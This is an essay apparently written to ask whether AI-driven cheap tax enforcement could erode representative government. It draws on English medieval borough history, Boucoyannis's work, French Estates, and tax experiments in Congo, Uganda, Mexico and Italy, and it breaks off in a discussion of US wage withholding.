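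*How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer, 2022) tests whether Farm Grants led to seats in Parliament. It traces the history of 554 English boroughs (towns with a market and a trading community) that existed by 1348. Ninety of them had a Farm Grant by then.

Parliament dealt with a different kind of tax, the extraordinary taxes a king could ask for on top of his regular income in an emergency such as a war. Until the middle of the thirteenth century, custom fixed the amounts, so nobody had to value a merchant's stock. After 1250 the king switched to taxing a share of people's movable wealth. This brought in more money as trade grew, but royal officials needed local help to assess each taxpayer's goods. In the same half-century, kings began to summon representatives of counties and towns as well as lords and senior clergy.

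Two knights represented each county, including its ordinary towns. This arrangement worked less well for self-taxing towns, where the sheriff had limited authority and the townspeople collected their own taxes. Angelucci and colleagues argue that the king therefore summoned these towns separately to secure their cooperation.

| Type of town | Number of towns | Share with their own seats in Parliament by 1348 |
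| --- | --- | --- |
| Farm Grant, plus charters restricting royal officials' entry | 39 | 87% |
| Farm Grant only | 51 | 59% |
| No Farm Grant | 464 | 14% |

Towns where royal officials found it harder to operate were more likely to have their own seats. In the working paper, self-taxing towns were 47 percentage points more likely than others to have seats, after accounting for whether the king owned the town. The American Economic Association's *The economic origins of self-governance* (2022), a summary of the published article, gives a difference of about 40 points. The order of events also fits, since 58 of the 64 self-taxing towns with seats received the grant before the seats.

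A rich port might have obtained both the grant and the seat because it was rich. Angelucci and colleagues therefore compare the king's boroughs, about a quarter of the total, with those owned by lords and churches. The king gave Farm Grants to 74 of his 145 towns, while other owners gave them to only 16 of their 409. The king's towns on a navigable river, the coast or a Roman road were 20 to 28 percentage points more likely to have a seat than his other towns. In towns with other owners, these advantages still brought trade and people but made little difference to representation. So trade alone doesn't seem to have won a town a seat.

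Using this contrast to isolate the effect of a Farm Grant gives an estimate of 64 points, with a margin of error from about 30 to 98. Geography predicts only moderately well which towns got grants, so I put more weight on the pattern than on the number. The pattern holds even in a comparison of the poorer half of the king's towns with the richer half of the other towns. But the king did not hand out grants at random, and no record survives of how sheriffs chose which towns to summon.

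Lords were more reluctant than the king to give Farm Grants. Most had small territories, and many kept a castle or house in the town, so they knew what was going on there. Those with the smallest territories gave almost no grants. Earls and archbishops, who had larger territories, gave more, but only about a fifth as often as the king. The *AMV Online Appendix* compares Bridport, a royal town, with Faversham, which started out with similar wealth and access to trade but came under the control of an abbot. The abbot appointed a steward and charged townspeople for displaying goods in the market. This fits the idea that an owner who can see what people earn has less reason to let them govern themselves. But a nearby abbot could also bully people more easily than a distant king could, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

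All this helps explain which towns sat in Parliament. It doesn't explain why England had a Parliament in the first place.

### Taxes in exchange for redress

The traditional answer is that when kings at war asked for money, their subjects asked them to remedy grievances in return. Many of those grievances concerned Magna Carta, the charter that rebel barons forced on King John in 1215. By 1400, Parliament had responded to tax demands forty times by asking the king to reconfirm it.

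Subjects did sometimes refuse to grant taxes. Henry III asked his barons for ten grants after 1237, and they turned down every one. By 1297, Edward I had imposed several heavy taxes, and he wanted men to fight abroad without him. That year he promised to seek "common assent" for future levies and abolished an unpopular tax on wool.

These gains didn't last. Disputes in 1300 and 1301 showed that the promise of assent was worth little, and the wool tax returned in 1303. Parliament opposed the tax for the next forty years and eventually won a say over it, but didn't get it abolished.

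Parliament had to pay for the same promise forty times, which shows that the king wasn't keeping it. Before the settlement of 1688–89, taxpayers mostly got promises that the king could break. This is the commitment problem that North and Weingast describe, and they argue that only the settlement solved it.

The self-taxing towns helped Parliament survive long enough to reach that settlement. When civil war broke out in 1642, 23% of them raised volunteers to fight for Parliament, compared with less than 2% of other towns. The self-taxing towns stood to lose their liberties if the king won, and they had experience of organising themselves.

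### Did strong kings create Parliament?

The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis presents the most serious challenge to the bargaining story. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015) argues that representation grew out of royal strength, because only a strong king could make people attend assemblies, bind them to what they agreed there and tax the powerful.

The timing supports her. Parliament conventionally dates from 1216 and had taken its mature form by 1295, so the struggles of the seventeenth century cannot explain how it began. Royal power came before Parliament. Henry II had built up the royal courts and administration from 1154, and John used them to extract enormous sums for almost two decades before his barons rebelled. On this reading, Magna Carta was a response to a king who could take too much, and his defeat in France only gave the barons a chance to rebel. Only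 two of the charter's 63 articles dealt with taxation, and later versions left both out.

Attending Parliament was also a duty before it became a right. Lords held their land from the Crown and had to come when the king summoned them. He could punish those who stayed away without a written excuse. Counties and towns had to send representatives and pay their expenses, which for a knight could come to twice the daily wage for military service. Few early members served again. Men began competing for seats only once Parliament had gained some power, and by the early 1400s it needed laws to stop outsiders from taking them.

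The king insisted that representatives come with full powers, an idea borrowed from Roman law, where an agent in court could bind his client. A town whose representative had agreed to a tax could not reject it afterwards. Enforcing this across the kingdom took much administration. Between 1313 and 1316, county courts and town assemblies probably held about 640 elections on the king's orders.

In Boucoyannis's account, the taxation of nobles mattered most. Nobles who could not escape taxes had a reason to attend parliament, where the king raised taxes, and to organise against him there. Townsmen were too weak to do this alone. Representatives of counties and towns, known as the Commons, attended only 6 of the 50 English parliaments between 1258 and 1286, and began attending regularly only after 1327. Several Spanish kingdoms had brought towns into their assemblies earlier, but their rulers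 could not tax the nobility effectively, and the assemblies eventually lost their power.

She also points out that taxes were higher where there was more consent. In the 1290s England could match France in soldiers and money, though it had less than a fifth of France's population and much less than a quarter of its wealth. If subjects used Parliament mainly to hold taxes down, they had little success.

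Her later book, *Kings as Judges*, adds that kings asked for taxes too irregularly to keep an institution going. Nobles came regularly because Parliament also made laws, heard cases and received petitions. If so, cheaper tax collection would have removed only one of the reasons to keep Parliament.

### Why French bargaining did not produce a parliament

France is a hard case for the simple bargaining theory, because its subjects bargained harder than the English and ended up with less. French assemblies, known as Estates, claimed the right to judge whether a war was necessary. They refused to pay for wars that were only threatened, and sometimes got their money back if no fighting followed. Delegates often said they had no authority to decide and would have to consult the people at home.

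In 1355, with the kingdom facing attack, the Estates offered to pay for its defence in return for regular meetings, a share in government, and control over how the tax was collected and spent. They also wanted nobles to pay more than rich commoners. The nobles didn't comply, and the deal collapsed.

France's national assembly, the Estates-General, did not meet between 1614 and the Revolution in 1789. Some provincial assemblies, such as those in Brittany and Languedoc, survived and went on raising money for the Crown.

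Angelucci and colleagues attribute the difference to how elites bargained. In England, towns generally paid extraordinary taxes at a common rate, so they gained by resisting together. In France and Spain, kings gave local elites profitable tax-collecting posts in return for loyalty and credit. Towns paid different rates, so each had more to gain from a private favour than from a common tax policy. The elites passed much of the tax burden on to the poor. Both they and the king benefited from this arrangement, so neither had much use for an assembly.

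French elites therefore had plenty of leverage, but they used it to gain privileges. Leverage produces representation only if the people who hold it bargain together.

The French case partly supports the worry about AI, since the assembly declined once the king could raise money without it. But he did so by sharing the proceeds with local elites, and the French system raised less than the English one. A ruler with cheap and effective enforcement would not need to share revenue with elites to do without an assembly.

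Other comparisons count against a simple link between needing money and sharing power. *Window of Opportunity* (2023), an article on war and the origins of parliaments, notes that wars were common in many parts of Eurasia where parliaments never emerged. In *Power over the most Powerful*, a short restatement of her argument, Boucoyannis accepts that no single cause, including royal strength, fully explains the pattern.

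### What happens when a ruler gets stronger?

Defenders of the bargaining theory can reply that forcing a baron to come to Westminster is much easier than collecting a tax from every household in his county. The king demanded representatives with full powers because their communities could otherwise obstruct what he wanted, so consent made enforcement easier. Even a strong Crown was most likely to summon the towns its officials found hardest to control, which also supports their theory.

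The high taxes also fit the bargaining theory, since quasi-voluntary compliance can raise more revenue than force. Levi calls it a paradox that the weakness of English kings led to a Parliament that increased their capacity to tax. Boucoyannis replies that this capacity came before Parliament. Both could be partly right, because a king strong enough to tax his nobles might still be able to tax them more heavily with their consent.

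The disagreement matters more for what each theory predicts when a ruler's power to enforce taxes rises:

- If representation is mainly the price of cooperation, a ruler who needs less cooperation will offer less representation. An existing assembly will lose influence unless something else protects it.
- If representation is mainly a response to effective taxation, better enforcement could strengthen it. People who used to avoid taxes would start paying, and would then want a say in how the government used the money.

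The prediction that better enforcement strengthens representation applies only if the ruler taxes people who are powerful enough to resist and able to organise. A tax authority that used AI to finally make the richest families pay might meet these conditions, but one that pursued small traders and left those families alone would not.

One way to reconcile the theories is to suppose that representation is most likely at intermediate levels of royal power. A very weak king cannot bring everyone into a single negotiation, so he strikes separate deals, as in France. A stronger king can, but he still needs their help to collect taxes efficiently, as in England. A king who could collect efficiently without help would have little reason to call an assembly. Imperial China may have come closer to this, though its emperors struggled to control distant officials.

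*Kings as Judges* describes how the English Crown conscripted many of its subjects to do judicial work that paid officials did in France. The king was strong partly because he could make other people govern for him, but those people could do the work badly or stop. Software that took over assessing and collecting taxes would give a ruler strength without that dependence, so I think Boucoyannis's history is less reassuring about AI than it first appears.

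### Taxes and government in modern countries

The English evidence is about whether lords and merchants got a voice. Modern studies mostly measure a different outcome, either votes for everyone or better public services.

Michael Ross's *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test two versions of the theory that taxation leads to democracy. People demand representation either when taxes rise relative to their income or when taxes rise relative to the services they get back.

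Suppose two authoritarian governments each raise taxes from 15% to 20% of national income. One spends the extra money on clinics and roads, and the other on the ruler's relatives. If taxes alone led to democracy, both governments should face the same pressure to democratize. If people care about what they get for their money, only the government that wastes it should. Ross found support for the explanation that takes services into account, and none for the one based on taxes alone.

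Given this result, rulers who used cheap enforcement to collect more tax might face no new demands if they spent the money well, but a great many if they kept it. But Ross did not measure how hard taxes were to collect, so his study cannot show whether taxpayers' demands would have less influence once rulers could collect without their cooperation.

Measuring taxes relative to services is also awkward, because a government with plenty of oil can provide a lot of services for very little tax, so the measure partly picks up dependence on oil. Wilson Prichard, Paola Salardi and Paul Segal returned to the question in *Taxation, Non-tax Revenue and Democracy* (2018), using a new dataset that separates tax from other revenue more carefully. They found that governments relying more on non-tax revenue tended to be less democratic. This supports the idea that a state's need for its citizens' money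 matters, but provides much less evidence about whether the difficulty of collecting that money matters.

In *The Fiscal Contract*, Jeffrey Timmons (2005) concludes from data on about ninety countries that different groups get what they pay for in taxes. States that taxed the rich more, as a share of national income, protected property rights better, and states that taxed the poor more provided better basic services. He found no sign that governments were taxing one group to benefit the other.

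Tax records rarely show directly who bears a tax, so this line of research treats progressive taxes as taxes on the rich and regressive ones as taxes on the poor. This approximation is reasonable but rough. Causation could also run the other way, since a country with honest courts will protect property better and probably find it easier to tax high incomes.

Even if Timmons is right, services don't have to come from bargaining, because a ruler who depends on workers' taxes has his own reason to keep them healthy. Citizens could therefore lose their influence under cheap enforcement and still have clinics, and a study that measured only services would not detect the loss.

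Isabela Mares and Didac Queralt show in *The Non-Democratic Origins of Income Taxation* (2015) that countries with a restricted franchise tended to adopt the income tax earlier, which is evidence against the idea that governments had to offer votes to get it. Landowners who dominated politics had reason to favour a tax that would fall on the new industrial wealth.

Boucoyannis cites the same pattern as a sign that effective taxation can come before wider voting rights. It shows that elites who were themselves represented could tax other people without giving them representation, so it is risky to treat an assembly's consent as the consent of taxpayers in general. It doesn't show that the tax caused the later extension of the vote.

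### Whose leverage did the bargain protect?

For most of its history, the English bargain protected a small minority. All burgesses could in principle vote for their town's officials, but councils of wealthy men, mostly merchants, often chose them instead. Even the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave seats to new industrial towns, only raised the share of the population that could vote from 3% to a little over 6%.

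The bargain between ruler and taxpayers could harm people outside it. In 1290, Edward I wanted the largest tax of his reign, about £110,000, and Parliament asked him to expel the Jews in return. Historians often present this as a sign of Parliament's growing bargaining power. Boucoyannis points out that the expulsion cost Edward very little, because the Crown had already taxed the Jewish community into poverty, taking more than half of its capital by 1258. Edward kept his promise to expel them within months, although kings repeatedly broke their promises about Magna Carta throughout the century.

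The Jews are the clearest case in this history of people who were heavily taxed but had no leverage. They had been one of the Crown's most profitable sources of tax, but this brought them no representation because they were easy to tax and had no way to resist. Once their money was gone, the king had no reason to protect them.

Most people in Europe got the vote centuries after parliaments first met, and the bargain over taxes may have had little to do with it. If so, cheap tax enforcement would not remove the main source of their political power. But ordinary wage earners would also have little reason to conclude from the history of merchants and barons that paying taxes will earn them a say in government.

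### How well does the second premise hold up?

The premise was that taxpayers' leverage helped produce representation and still helps sustain it. The first part holds up in a narrower form. In England, control over tax collection helped particular towns get their own seats in Parliament, and there is good evidence that this was not just a side effect of their wealth. But the Crown was already strong, and it also called Parliament for other reasons. The evidence does not support the broader claim that rulers shared power simply because they were too weak to collect taxes.

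The claim that leverage still sustains representation is harder to assess. Some of the best evidence on persistence comes from 17 self-taxing towns that later lost much of their trade, for example because their harbours silted up. They fell behind other self-taxing towns in population and commerce, but still seem to have been more likely than ordinary towns to raise troops for Parliament in 1642. The estimated difference is 16 percentage points, compared with 23 for self-taxing towns that kept their trade, though the 16-point estimate is not very precise because it is based on so few towns.

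Support for the Reform Act was also about 16 points higher among members from self-taxing towns in the decisive vote of December 1831, though the two groups had barely differed that March. Angelucci and colleagues attribute the change to the election held between the votes, which was effectively a referendum on reform and so tied members more closely to what their towns wanted.

This suggests that political habits and institutions can outlast the economic conditions that created them, which is mildly reassuring about AI. But the towns with silted harbours kept their self-government after losing their trade, so their history shows only that representation can survive when taxpayers become poorer. It doesn't show whether representation can survive when the ruler no longer needs taxpayers' help to collect taxes.

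## Does being taxed make citizens demand more from government?

Taxpayers might demand a say in government because they can refuse to pay until it listens, or because they feel it is spending their money and owes them something in return. In bargaining theories, taxpayers get their way by refusing to pay, which cheap enforcement would make harder. The feeling of being owed something doesn't depend on being able to refuse, and cheap enforcement could even spread it, because people who used to evade taxes would start paying them.

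Historical evidence rarely separates the effect of paying taxes from the effect of being able to obstruct them, since the merchants who paid a king's taxes could usually obstruct them too. Experiments can separate these effects better because researchers can choose at random who has to pay.

### The first tax collectors in Kananga

Kananga is a city of about a million people in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2015 the national government split the country's 11 provinces into 26, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a diamond-rich territory and about 40% of its revenue. It turned to the property tax, which it had never tried to collect from ordinary households. It randomly chose which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit in 2016 and which they would visit later. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared the two groups across 356 neighbourhoods.

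Collectors went door to door, recorded each owner's name, wrote a taxpayer number on the house and asked for the tax on the spot. Most households owed about $2 a year, roughly one day's income. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

The national government had cancelled that year's elections, so Weigel could not study voting. He worked with the provincial government to create two other ways to take part: five public meetings with the finance minister, and a locked box in the city centre for anonymous evaluations of the government's performance. In neighbourhoods the collectors had not visited, 16% of surveyed owners came to a meeting or submitted an evaluation. The tax campaign raised that share by 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3 points either way.

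Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and time. The measurement came an average of eight months after the tax collectors' work, and the effect was no smaller where the gap was longer.

Few owners seem to have come only to ask how the new tax worked. Just 12% of the comments at the meetings were questions of that kind, and the evaluation form didn't mention taxes.

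The reason for this effect is harder to establish. Besides refusal and entitlement, Weigel considers whether the campaign made the government look capable enough to be worth lobbying. The three explanations predict different patterns among the people collectors visited.

| Why people took part | What we would expect | What Weigel found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They could refuse to pay until they got something | Owners on the tax register who have not paid take part most | Owners on the register took part more than those whom collectors had missed, by about 4 points, but non-payers took part no more than payers |
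| Paying made them feel entitled | Payers take part more than non-payers | No difference |
| The government now seemed worth lobbying | A larger effect where people had seen little of the state, after repeated visits, and among people living near the campaign | A larger effect where people had seen little of the state, but not after repeated visits or among people nearby |

Weigel concludes that refusal is the best explanation. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly linked paying tax to better government. One participant asked why people in his district should pay when its roads were so terrible.

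This conclusion is less secure than the finding that participation rose. Weigel notes that 86% of the participants in the visited neighbourhoods had not paid the tax. But nearly 90% of all owners there had not paid either, so the figure doesn't show that non-payers were especially keen to take part. He also treats participation by people who had paid as evidence against a pure bargaining explanation, because they had already given up their leverage. But they could still have refused to pay the following year.

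The evidence against entitlement has a weakness too, because people decided for themselves whether to pay. Weigel argues that this probably biased the comparison towards making payers look more active, so the lack of a difference is still informative. He also tried to isolate the effect of paying by using the chance assignment of better collectors to some neighbourhoods, but that estimate is far too imprecise to settle the matter.

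If people in Kananga came to bargain, automatic collection would have taken away what almost nine in ten owners had to bargain with. But it might still have brought them in if they came because the government had finally noticed them and seemed worth talking to.

### Demands from people who cannot refuse

Games in which players have no choice about paying give a cleaner test of entitlement. The political scientist Lucy Martin ran such games in Uganda. One player acted as a leader who decided how much of a common fund to share out, and the others could give up some of their own money to punish a leader who shared too little. Some players had to pay into the fund out of money they already held, while for others the fund was a windfall. Having to pay made players 12% more willing to punish the leader. Among players with the most experience of paying real taxes, the increase was 30%.

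Each game lasted a single round, so punishing a leader could not win the player a better deal next time, which makes bargaining an unlikely motive. Martin explains the punishment by loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Suppose one player starts with 10, pays in 4 and gets 2 back. Another starts with 6, pays nothing and receives 2 from a fund someone else paid into. Both end up with 8, but the first is angrier with the leader because he has lost 2 while the second has gained 2.

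The research sampled 371 residents of Kampala, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*. Punishing a stranger in a game is also much safer than confronting a real official. But the result matters here because the tax made players more demanding even though they could not refuse it.

Laura Paler's experiment in Indonesia, published in 2013, suggests that the effect depends on how much people know about the government's budget. *Taxation and accountability in developing countries* (Tsai, Toral and colleagues, 2018) describes how Paler randomly assigned who would pay a tax in a game and who would get a lot of information about the budget. Taxpayers were more willing to find out how the government spent its money. Among people with little information, taxpayers were also more willing to monitor the budget and to join a postcard campaign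 against the politician in office. Among people with a lot of information, paying the tax did not significantly affect whether they joined the campaign.

According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, a 2022 attempt to reproduce Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* from her own data and code reproduced seven of eight claims, four of them only approximately.

Other research finds that the source of public money hardly affects what citizens demand. In a survey experiment in Ghana and Uganda, Brandon de la Cuesta and co-authors asked people about public money that came from oil, aid or taxes. People were about as likely to sign a petition, text an official or donate to a group that monitors spending whichever source the money came from, and they thought officials equally likely to misuse all three. Tsai and colleagues found only four studies that had looked for a link between taxation and citizens'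 demands across several African countries. Three of them, including de la Cuesta's, found none.

These results conflict less than they appear to. A survey that tells people where public money came from takes nothing from them, whereas the players in Kampala felt the loss themselves. People may also regard their country's oil as theirs. In later experiments in both countries, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues found that people demand more when they feel more ownership over public money, whatever its source. Paying tax is then only one way to create that feeling. *Accountability and taxation*, another experimental study, connects this with Martin's explanation, since someone who thinks of public money as her own will experience its misuse as a loss.

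So people in a state funded by oil might make the same demands as taxpayers, but they couldn't back those demands by refusing to pay. A feeling of ownership makes people want more from a government, but it gives them leverage only if the government would lose something by ignoring them.

### Did governments respond?

Weigel did not measure whether the government in Kananga acted on the complaints. The government provides most services to areas larger than a single neighbourhood, and budgets change more slowly than opinions. The experiments in Uganda, Ghana and Indonesia concern attitudes and small acts of protest, so they can't show whether governments respond either.

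Tsai and colleagues review better evidence from Latin America. In Brazil, Lucie Gadenne studied a federal programme that helped town governments improve their tax offices, which is fairly close to what AI might do. The extra tax revenue led to 4–5% more school infrastructure and a modest improvement in its quality. Towns that received more money from the federal government showed no such improvement. In Colombia, Luis Martínez found that school enrolment, water quality and health insurance for the poor improved when an updated land register brought in more property tax. Oil royalties, which the law reserved for these purposes, improved none of them and increased corruption.

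Nobody knows how much of this was due to pressure from taxpayers. Martínez found that protests about local services became more likely as tax revenue rose. But a town that learns to keep good tax records may also get better at running schools, regardless of pressure from taxpayers. Voters in both countries elect their mayors, so the results are weak evidence about rulers who face no elections. They suggest, however, that a government doesn't have to become less responsive when it gets better at collecting taxes.

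The closest modern evidence that refusal itself works comes from another study of Brazil in the same review. Jeffrey Timmons and Francisco Garfias studied random federal audits of town governments and found that property tax revenue fell where auditors reported corruption and rose where they found none. Towns with revealed corruption were also more likely to adopt participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how to spend public money. The scandal alone might have pushed politicians to do this. But if losing revenue was part of the reason, that pressure existed only because people could easily avoid the property tax. With automatic collection, an embarrassing audit would still lose the mayor votes but would no longer reduce the town's tax revenue.

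### Italy's hidden buildings

Better enforcement can also be popular. Italy's Ghost Buildings programme compared aerial images with land-registry maps to find buildings that their owners had never declared. Casaburi and Troiano (2013) report in *Ghost-House Busters* that the programme led to the registration of two million buildings. They compared towns where it had more and less scope to increase enforcement, before and after it began.

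Casaburi and Troiano found that the re-election rate of local incumbents rose by 4.8% when the programme's intensity in a town was one standard deviation higher. The gain was larger where people were less tolerant of tax evasion and where the town provided services efficiently. The published version of *Ghost-House Busters* reports that local spending also increased. People who had been paying their taxes all along therefore benefited too.

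This fits Levi's account of quasi-voluntary compliance, in which people who pay want free-riders to pay too. The larger gain in well-run towns also suggests that voters cared what happened to the money.

But the study measured support for incumbents, not pressure on them, so it doesn't show whether the owners of the hidden buildings began to demand more once they had to pay. Honest taxpayers could reward their mayor because they already had the vote. A ruler who doesn't need votes would not have that reason to please them.

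Italy may soon provide a second case. The business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports that five senators have proposed a new search, this time using digital image analysis. Estimates put the number of irregular properties at around 4 million.

### Do people pay more when the government delivers?

Refusing to pay tax gives people leverage only if they would pay once the government did what they wanted. *The Fiscal Contract up Close* (Brockmeyer, Garfias and Suárez Serrato, 2024) tested whether people behave this way in Mexico City, where about 40% of households do not pay their annual property tax.

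Between 2009 and 2011, a programme called Hábitat built water pipes, sewers, roads and community centres in poor neighbourhoods. Twenty of the city's neighbourhoods, with almost 8,000 properties in total, were in a lottery for the programme, and 12 won. The programme spent $141 per property in those 12, compared with an average property tax payment of $38. The share of streets with piped water rose by 12 percentage points from a base of 76%. Across Mexico, people in the winning neighbourhoods also came to trust public officials slightly more.

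The owners did not pay more tax. They paid about 39% of what they owed on average, and the results make an increase of more than about 2 percentage points unlikely. Brockmeyer and her co-authors also looked for groups that responded more strongly, such as owners with small tax bills or owners whose neighbours mostly paid, and found none.

Letters that emphasised penalties led more owners to pay overdue property tax than letters that emphasised public services. In 2014 the city's finance ministry wrote to 80,000 owners with unpaid tax and sent nothing to another 10,000. Half the letters emphasised fines and the risk of losing the property. The others emphasised that the tax pays for local services, although they also mentioned penalties. Across the city, the penalty letter raised the share of owners who made a payment by 9.4 percentage points compared with no letter, and the services letter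 raised it by 4.9. In the Hábitat neighbourhoods, owners who had received both new infrastructure and a services letter paid no more than owners who had received only the letter.

Brockmeyer and colleagues conclude that none of the 40% who don't pay would do so in return for services. This seems reasonable for the kind of neighbourhoods they studied, but some owners there may have lacked the money. The federal government also covered half the programme's cost, so owners may not have felt that they owed the city much in return. Finally, the result concerns only people who weren't already paying. The other 60% may well pay partly because they think the bargain is fair, and the study doesn't show what they would do if services got worse.

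A government in Mexico City that wanted only revenue would have done better to send a threatening letter than to lay a water pipe. If AI makes such threats cheaper, the government could become less interested in laying pipes. But these owners seem to have gained no leverage by refusing to pay, since better services did not persuade them. Cheap enforcement would therefore take more of their money without much reducing their political influence.

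Cheap AI enforcement could harm taxpayers in ways that revenue figures leave out. In *Taxing Property in Developing Countries*, Brockmeyer, Estefan and colleagues estimate that stricter enforcement in Mexico raises revenue but reduces people's welfare, whereas higher tax rates increase both. In their model, enforcement hurts people by threatening them with fines and the loss of their property.

### When the state already knows its taxpayers

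Most property owners in Kananga had never been on a tax register, so the campaign changed their relationship with the state in a way that better software in a rich country would not. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, cautions that the study can't show whether the effect fades as people get used to paying, or whether a small increase in enforcement would have any effect. The campaign had a larger effect in neighbourhoods that had seen little of the state before, which suggests the effect would be smaller where everyone has been on the tax register for decades.

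Martin's results suggest the opposite, since experienced taxpayers responded the most. But experience of paying tax was not randomly assigned, and Ugandans with a lot of it probably differ from others in education and income.

Owners in Kananga owed about a day's income, while workers in rich countries often pay a large part of what they earn. A bigger tax should give people more reason to care how the government spends it. But workers in rich countries may already have made their demands through parties, unions and elections, in which case further enforcement would prompt fewer new ones.

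Most importantly, people in Kananga could easily refuse to pay. Most owners thought the government would punish refusal, but it rarely did. People could therefore attend a meeting with their tax still unpaid and tell the finance minister what they wanted in return. A worker whose tax is deducted automatically from her wages cannot withhold it like this, however much she wants better roads.

A rich country that used AI to close its remaining gaps in tax enforcement would mostly catch landlords, self-employed people and others who had been hiding income. They might become interested in public spending, as the entitlement mechanism predicts, or they might only resent the tax. None of these experiments followed people caught after years of evasion.

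### Taxes that people don't notice

People must know they are paying a tax before they can feel that paying it entitles them to a say in government. Many taxes are hard to notice. Shoppers who pay value added tax, for example, usually see only the final price. Economists call this an indirect tax because the shop hands the money to the government for the shopper.

In games in Uganda, de la Cuesta et al. (2020) found that hidden indirect taxes gave people little sense of ownership over the budget and made them less willing to punish leaders who passed on too little money. A separate survey experiment indicated that Ugandans don't notice even very common indirect taxes. In Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado et al. (2024) similarly found that low awareness of taxes made it harder for people to feel that tax revenue was theirs.

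If taxing people makes them demand more from government, rulers have a reason to hide taxes. In Kananga, everyone the collectors registered became more likely to take part in politics, but only about one in nine paid, so the government got many complaints relative to the revenue it raised. Weigel suggests that governments that expect this response may prefer taxes on trade and consumption, which people experience only as higher prices. That could help explain why many undemocratic governments in poor countries rely so little on property and income taxes.

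A government can also hide a tax with good intentions. In *Tax Salience*, Craig and Sher (2026) model people who notice only part of the tax they pay. If people notice half of a 30% tax, they decide how much to work as if the rate were 15%. They work more than they would if they saw the full rate, so the government can redistribute more with less harm to the economy. In the model, making taxes more visible always reduces equality. Craig and Sher weigh this against honesty, since obscuring a tax may amount to deceiving people. They also note that governments sometimes obscure taxes to influence how people vote rather than how much they work.

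Tax collection in Kananga was highly visible, with an official at the door and a number on the wall. Automatic collection could be almost invisible. If the state worked out what someone owed and took it before the money reached her account, she would never receive a demand or decide whether to pay. Judging by the experiments in Uganda, few people would feel entitled to something in return for such a tax or mobilise over it, even though they could no longer refuse to pay.

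The outcome might be better if the tax were just as automatic but every payslip or bank statement clearly showed the amount. The nearest evidence comes from Martin's games, where players could not refuse to pay but could see exactly what they had lost. They punished leaders more as a result.

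## Earlier falls in enforcement cost: withholding, third-party reporting and electronic invoices

Governments began collecting taxes automatically long before AI. During the twentieth century, rich countries made employers report wages and deduct income tax from them, which left most workers with no practical way to hide their earnings. If representation depended only on the high cost of enforcement, parliaments and elections should have weakened as these systems spread.

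Evasion is much lower on income that third parties report. *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?* (Kleven, Kreiner and Saez, 2015) cites an estimate by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, that puts evasion at 56% for personal income with little or no third-party reporting and below 5% for income with substantial reporting. For wages, which employers both report and withhold tax from, the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *IRS Estimates a $625 Billion Tax Gap* gives a misreporting rate of 1%. Auditors probably miss some cash wages, but 1% is far below the 10% of income that the illustration with invented figures assumed taxpayers could still hide under cheap monitoring. By that measure, American wage earners lost most of their ability to hide income decades ago.

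The IRS projects that taxpayers paid about 85% of their 2022 taxes voluntarily and on time. Better detection would mostly affect the people who owe the remaining 15%.

### Why a large firm struggles to keep false books

An American employer reports each worker's yearly pay to the government and sends the worker a copy, which she uses to fill in her tax return. If she reports less, the mismatch can trigger an audit. The employer also withholds tax from her pay and sends it to the government before she files.

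To cheat, an employee needs her employer to understate her pay as well. The employer may gain nothing from this. A firm deducts wages when calculating its taxable profit, so reporting lower wages raises its reported profit. The two of them would have to hide some of the firm's sales too, and then share the tax they saved.

Kleven and his co-authors explain why such a deal tends to fail in a large firm. A company with hundreds of workers needs accurate accounts to know what it earns and whom it has paid, so to evade tax it has to keep a second, false set for the government. Many employees see the accurate set, and any of them can expose it through carelessness or out of resentment, guilt or hope of a reward. The United States pays whistleblowers 15–30% of the tax it recovers in cases worth more than $2 million.

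In the simplest version of their model, each of N employees has a small chance, ε, of revealing the true books. A firm that gets caught pays the evaded tax plus a fine of θ times that tax. Evasion pays only while

[1 − (1 − ε)^N] × (1 + θ) < 1

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one employee talks. Suppose that chance is 1% for each employee and the fine is half the evaded tax:

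| Employees | Chance that someone reveals the true books | Expected cost of evading $1 of tax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5% | $0.07 |
| 50 | 39% | $0.59 |
| 110 | 67% | $1.00 |
| 500 | 99% | $1.49 |

With these invented numbers, a family shop can evade tax fairly safely, while a firm with more than about 110 employees loses money by trying. The government doesn't need heavy fines or frequent audits, which helps explain why people in rich countries evade so little tax even though both are rare.

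In the model, every disclosure leads to a successful audit, and the government never catches anyone without a disclosure. Neither assumption is quite true, but the prediction about firm size fits random audits in Denmark, where firms with more employees evaded less. Large firms differ from small ones in other ways, such as handling less cash, so the number of potential informers may not fully explain the difference.

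Some people can still hide a lot of income under third-party reporting. If each employee knows only about her own pay, the firm gains most by concealing the pay of a few top earners, because that saves the most tax per person who has to keep quiet. Kleven and colleagues compare this with illegal corporate tax shelters, which only a few accountants may understand. Third-party reporting therefore limited ordinary employees' ability to evade tax much more than that of company owners and executives. The model also implies that a company that replaced most of its staff with software would have fewer people who could expose it.

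### How the United States began withholding tax from wages

The number of Americans who paid federal income tax rose from about 7 million in 1940 to 42 million by 1945. Desai (2014) describes this rise in *What a History of Tax Withholding Tells Us*.

Until 1943, most American taxpayers paid income tax each spring on what they had earned the year before. This worked well enough when taxpayers were few and rich. The Treasury began to worry once the tax reached ordinary workers, many of whom had never filed a return and had saved nothing towards the bill. Tax Notes (2024) recounts that five days before the 1943 deadline, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked his staff, "Suppose we have to go out and try to arrest five million people?"

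The government had tried withholding during the Civil War and again from 1913, but dropped the second version within a few years after businesses complained about the cost of collecting taxes for it. By the 1940s, however, employers were already withholding contributions and reporting wages under the Social Security programme of 1935. By the middle of 1940, officials had processed more than 312 million wage reports without electronic computers and matched over 99% of them to individual accounts. Even so, the head of the tax bureau thought withholding income tax would be unworkable.

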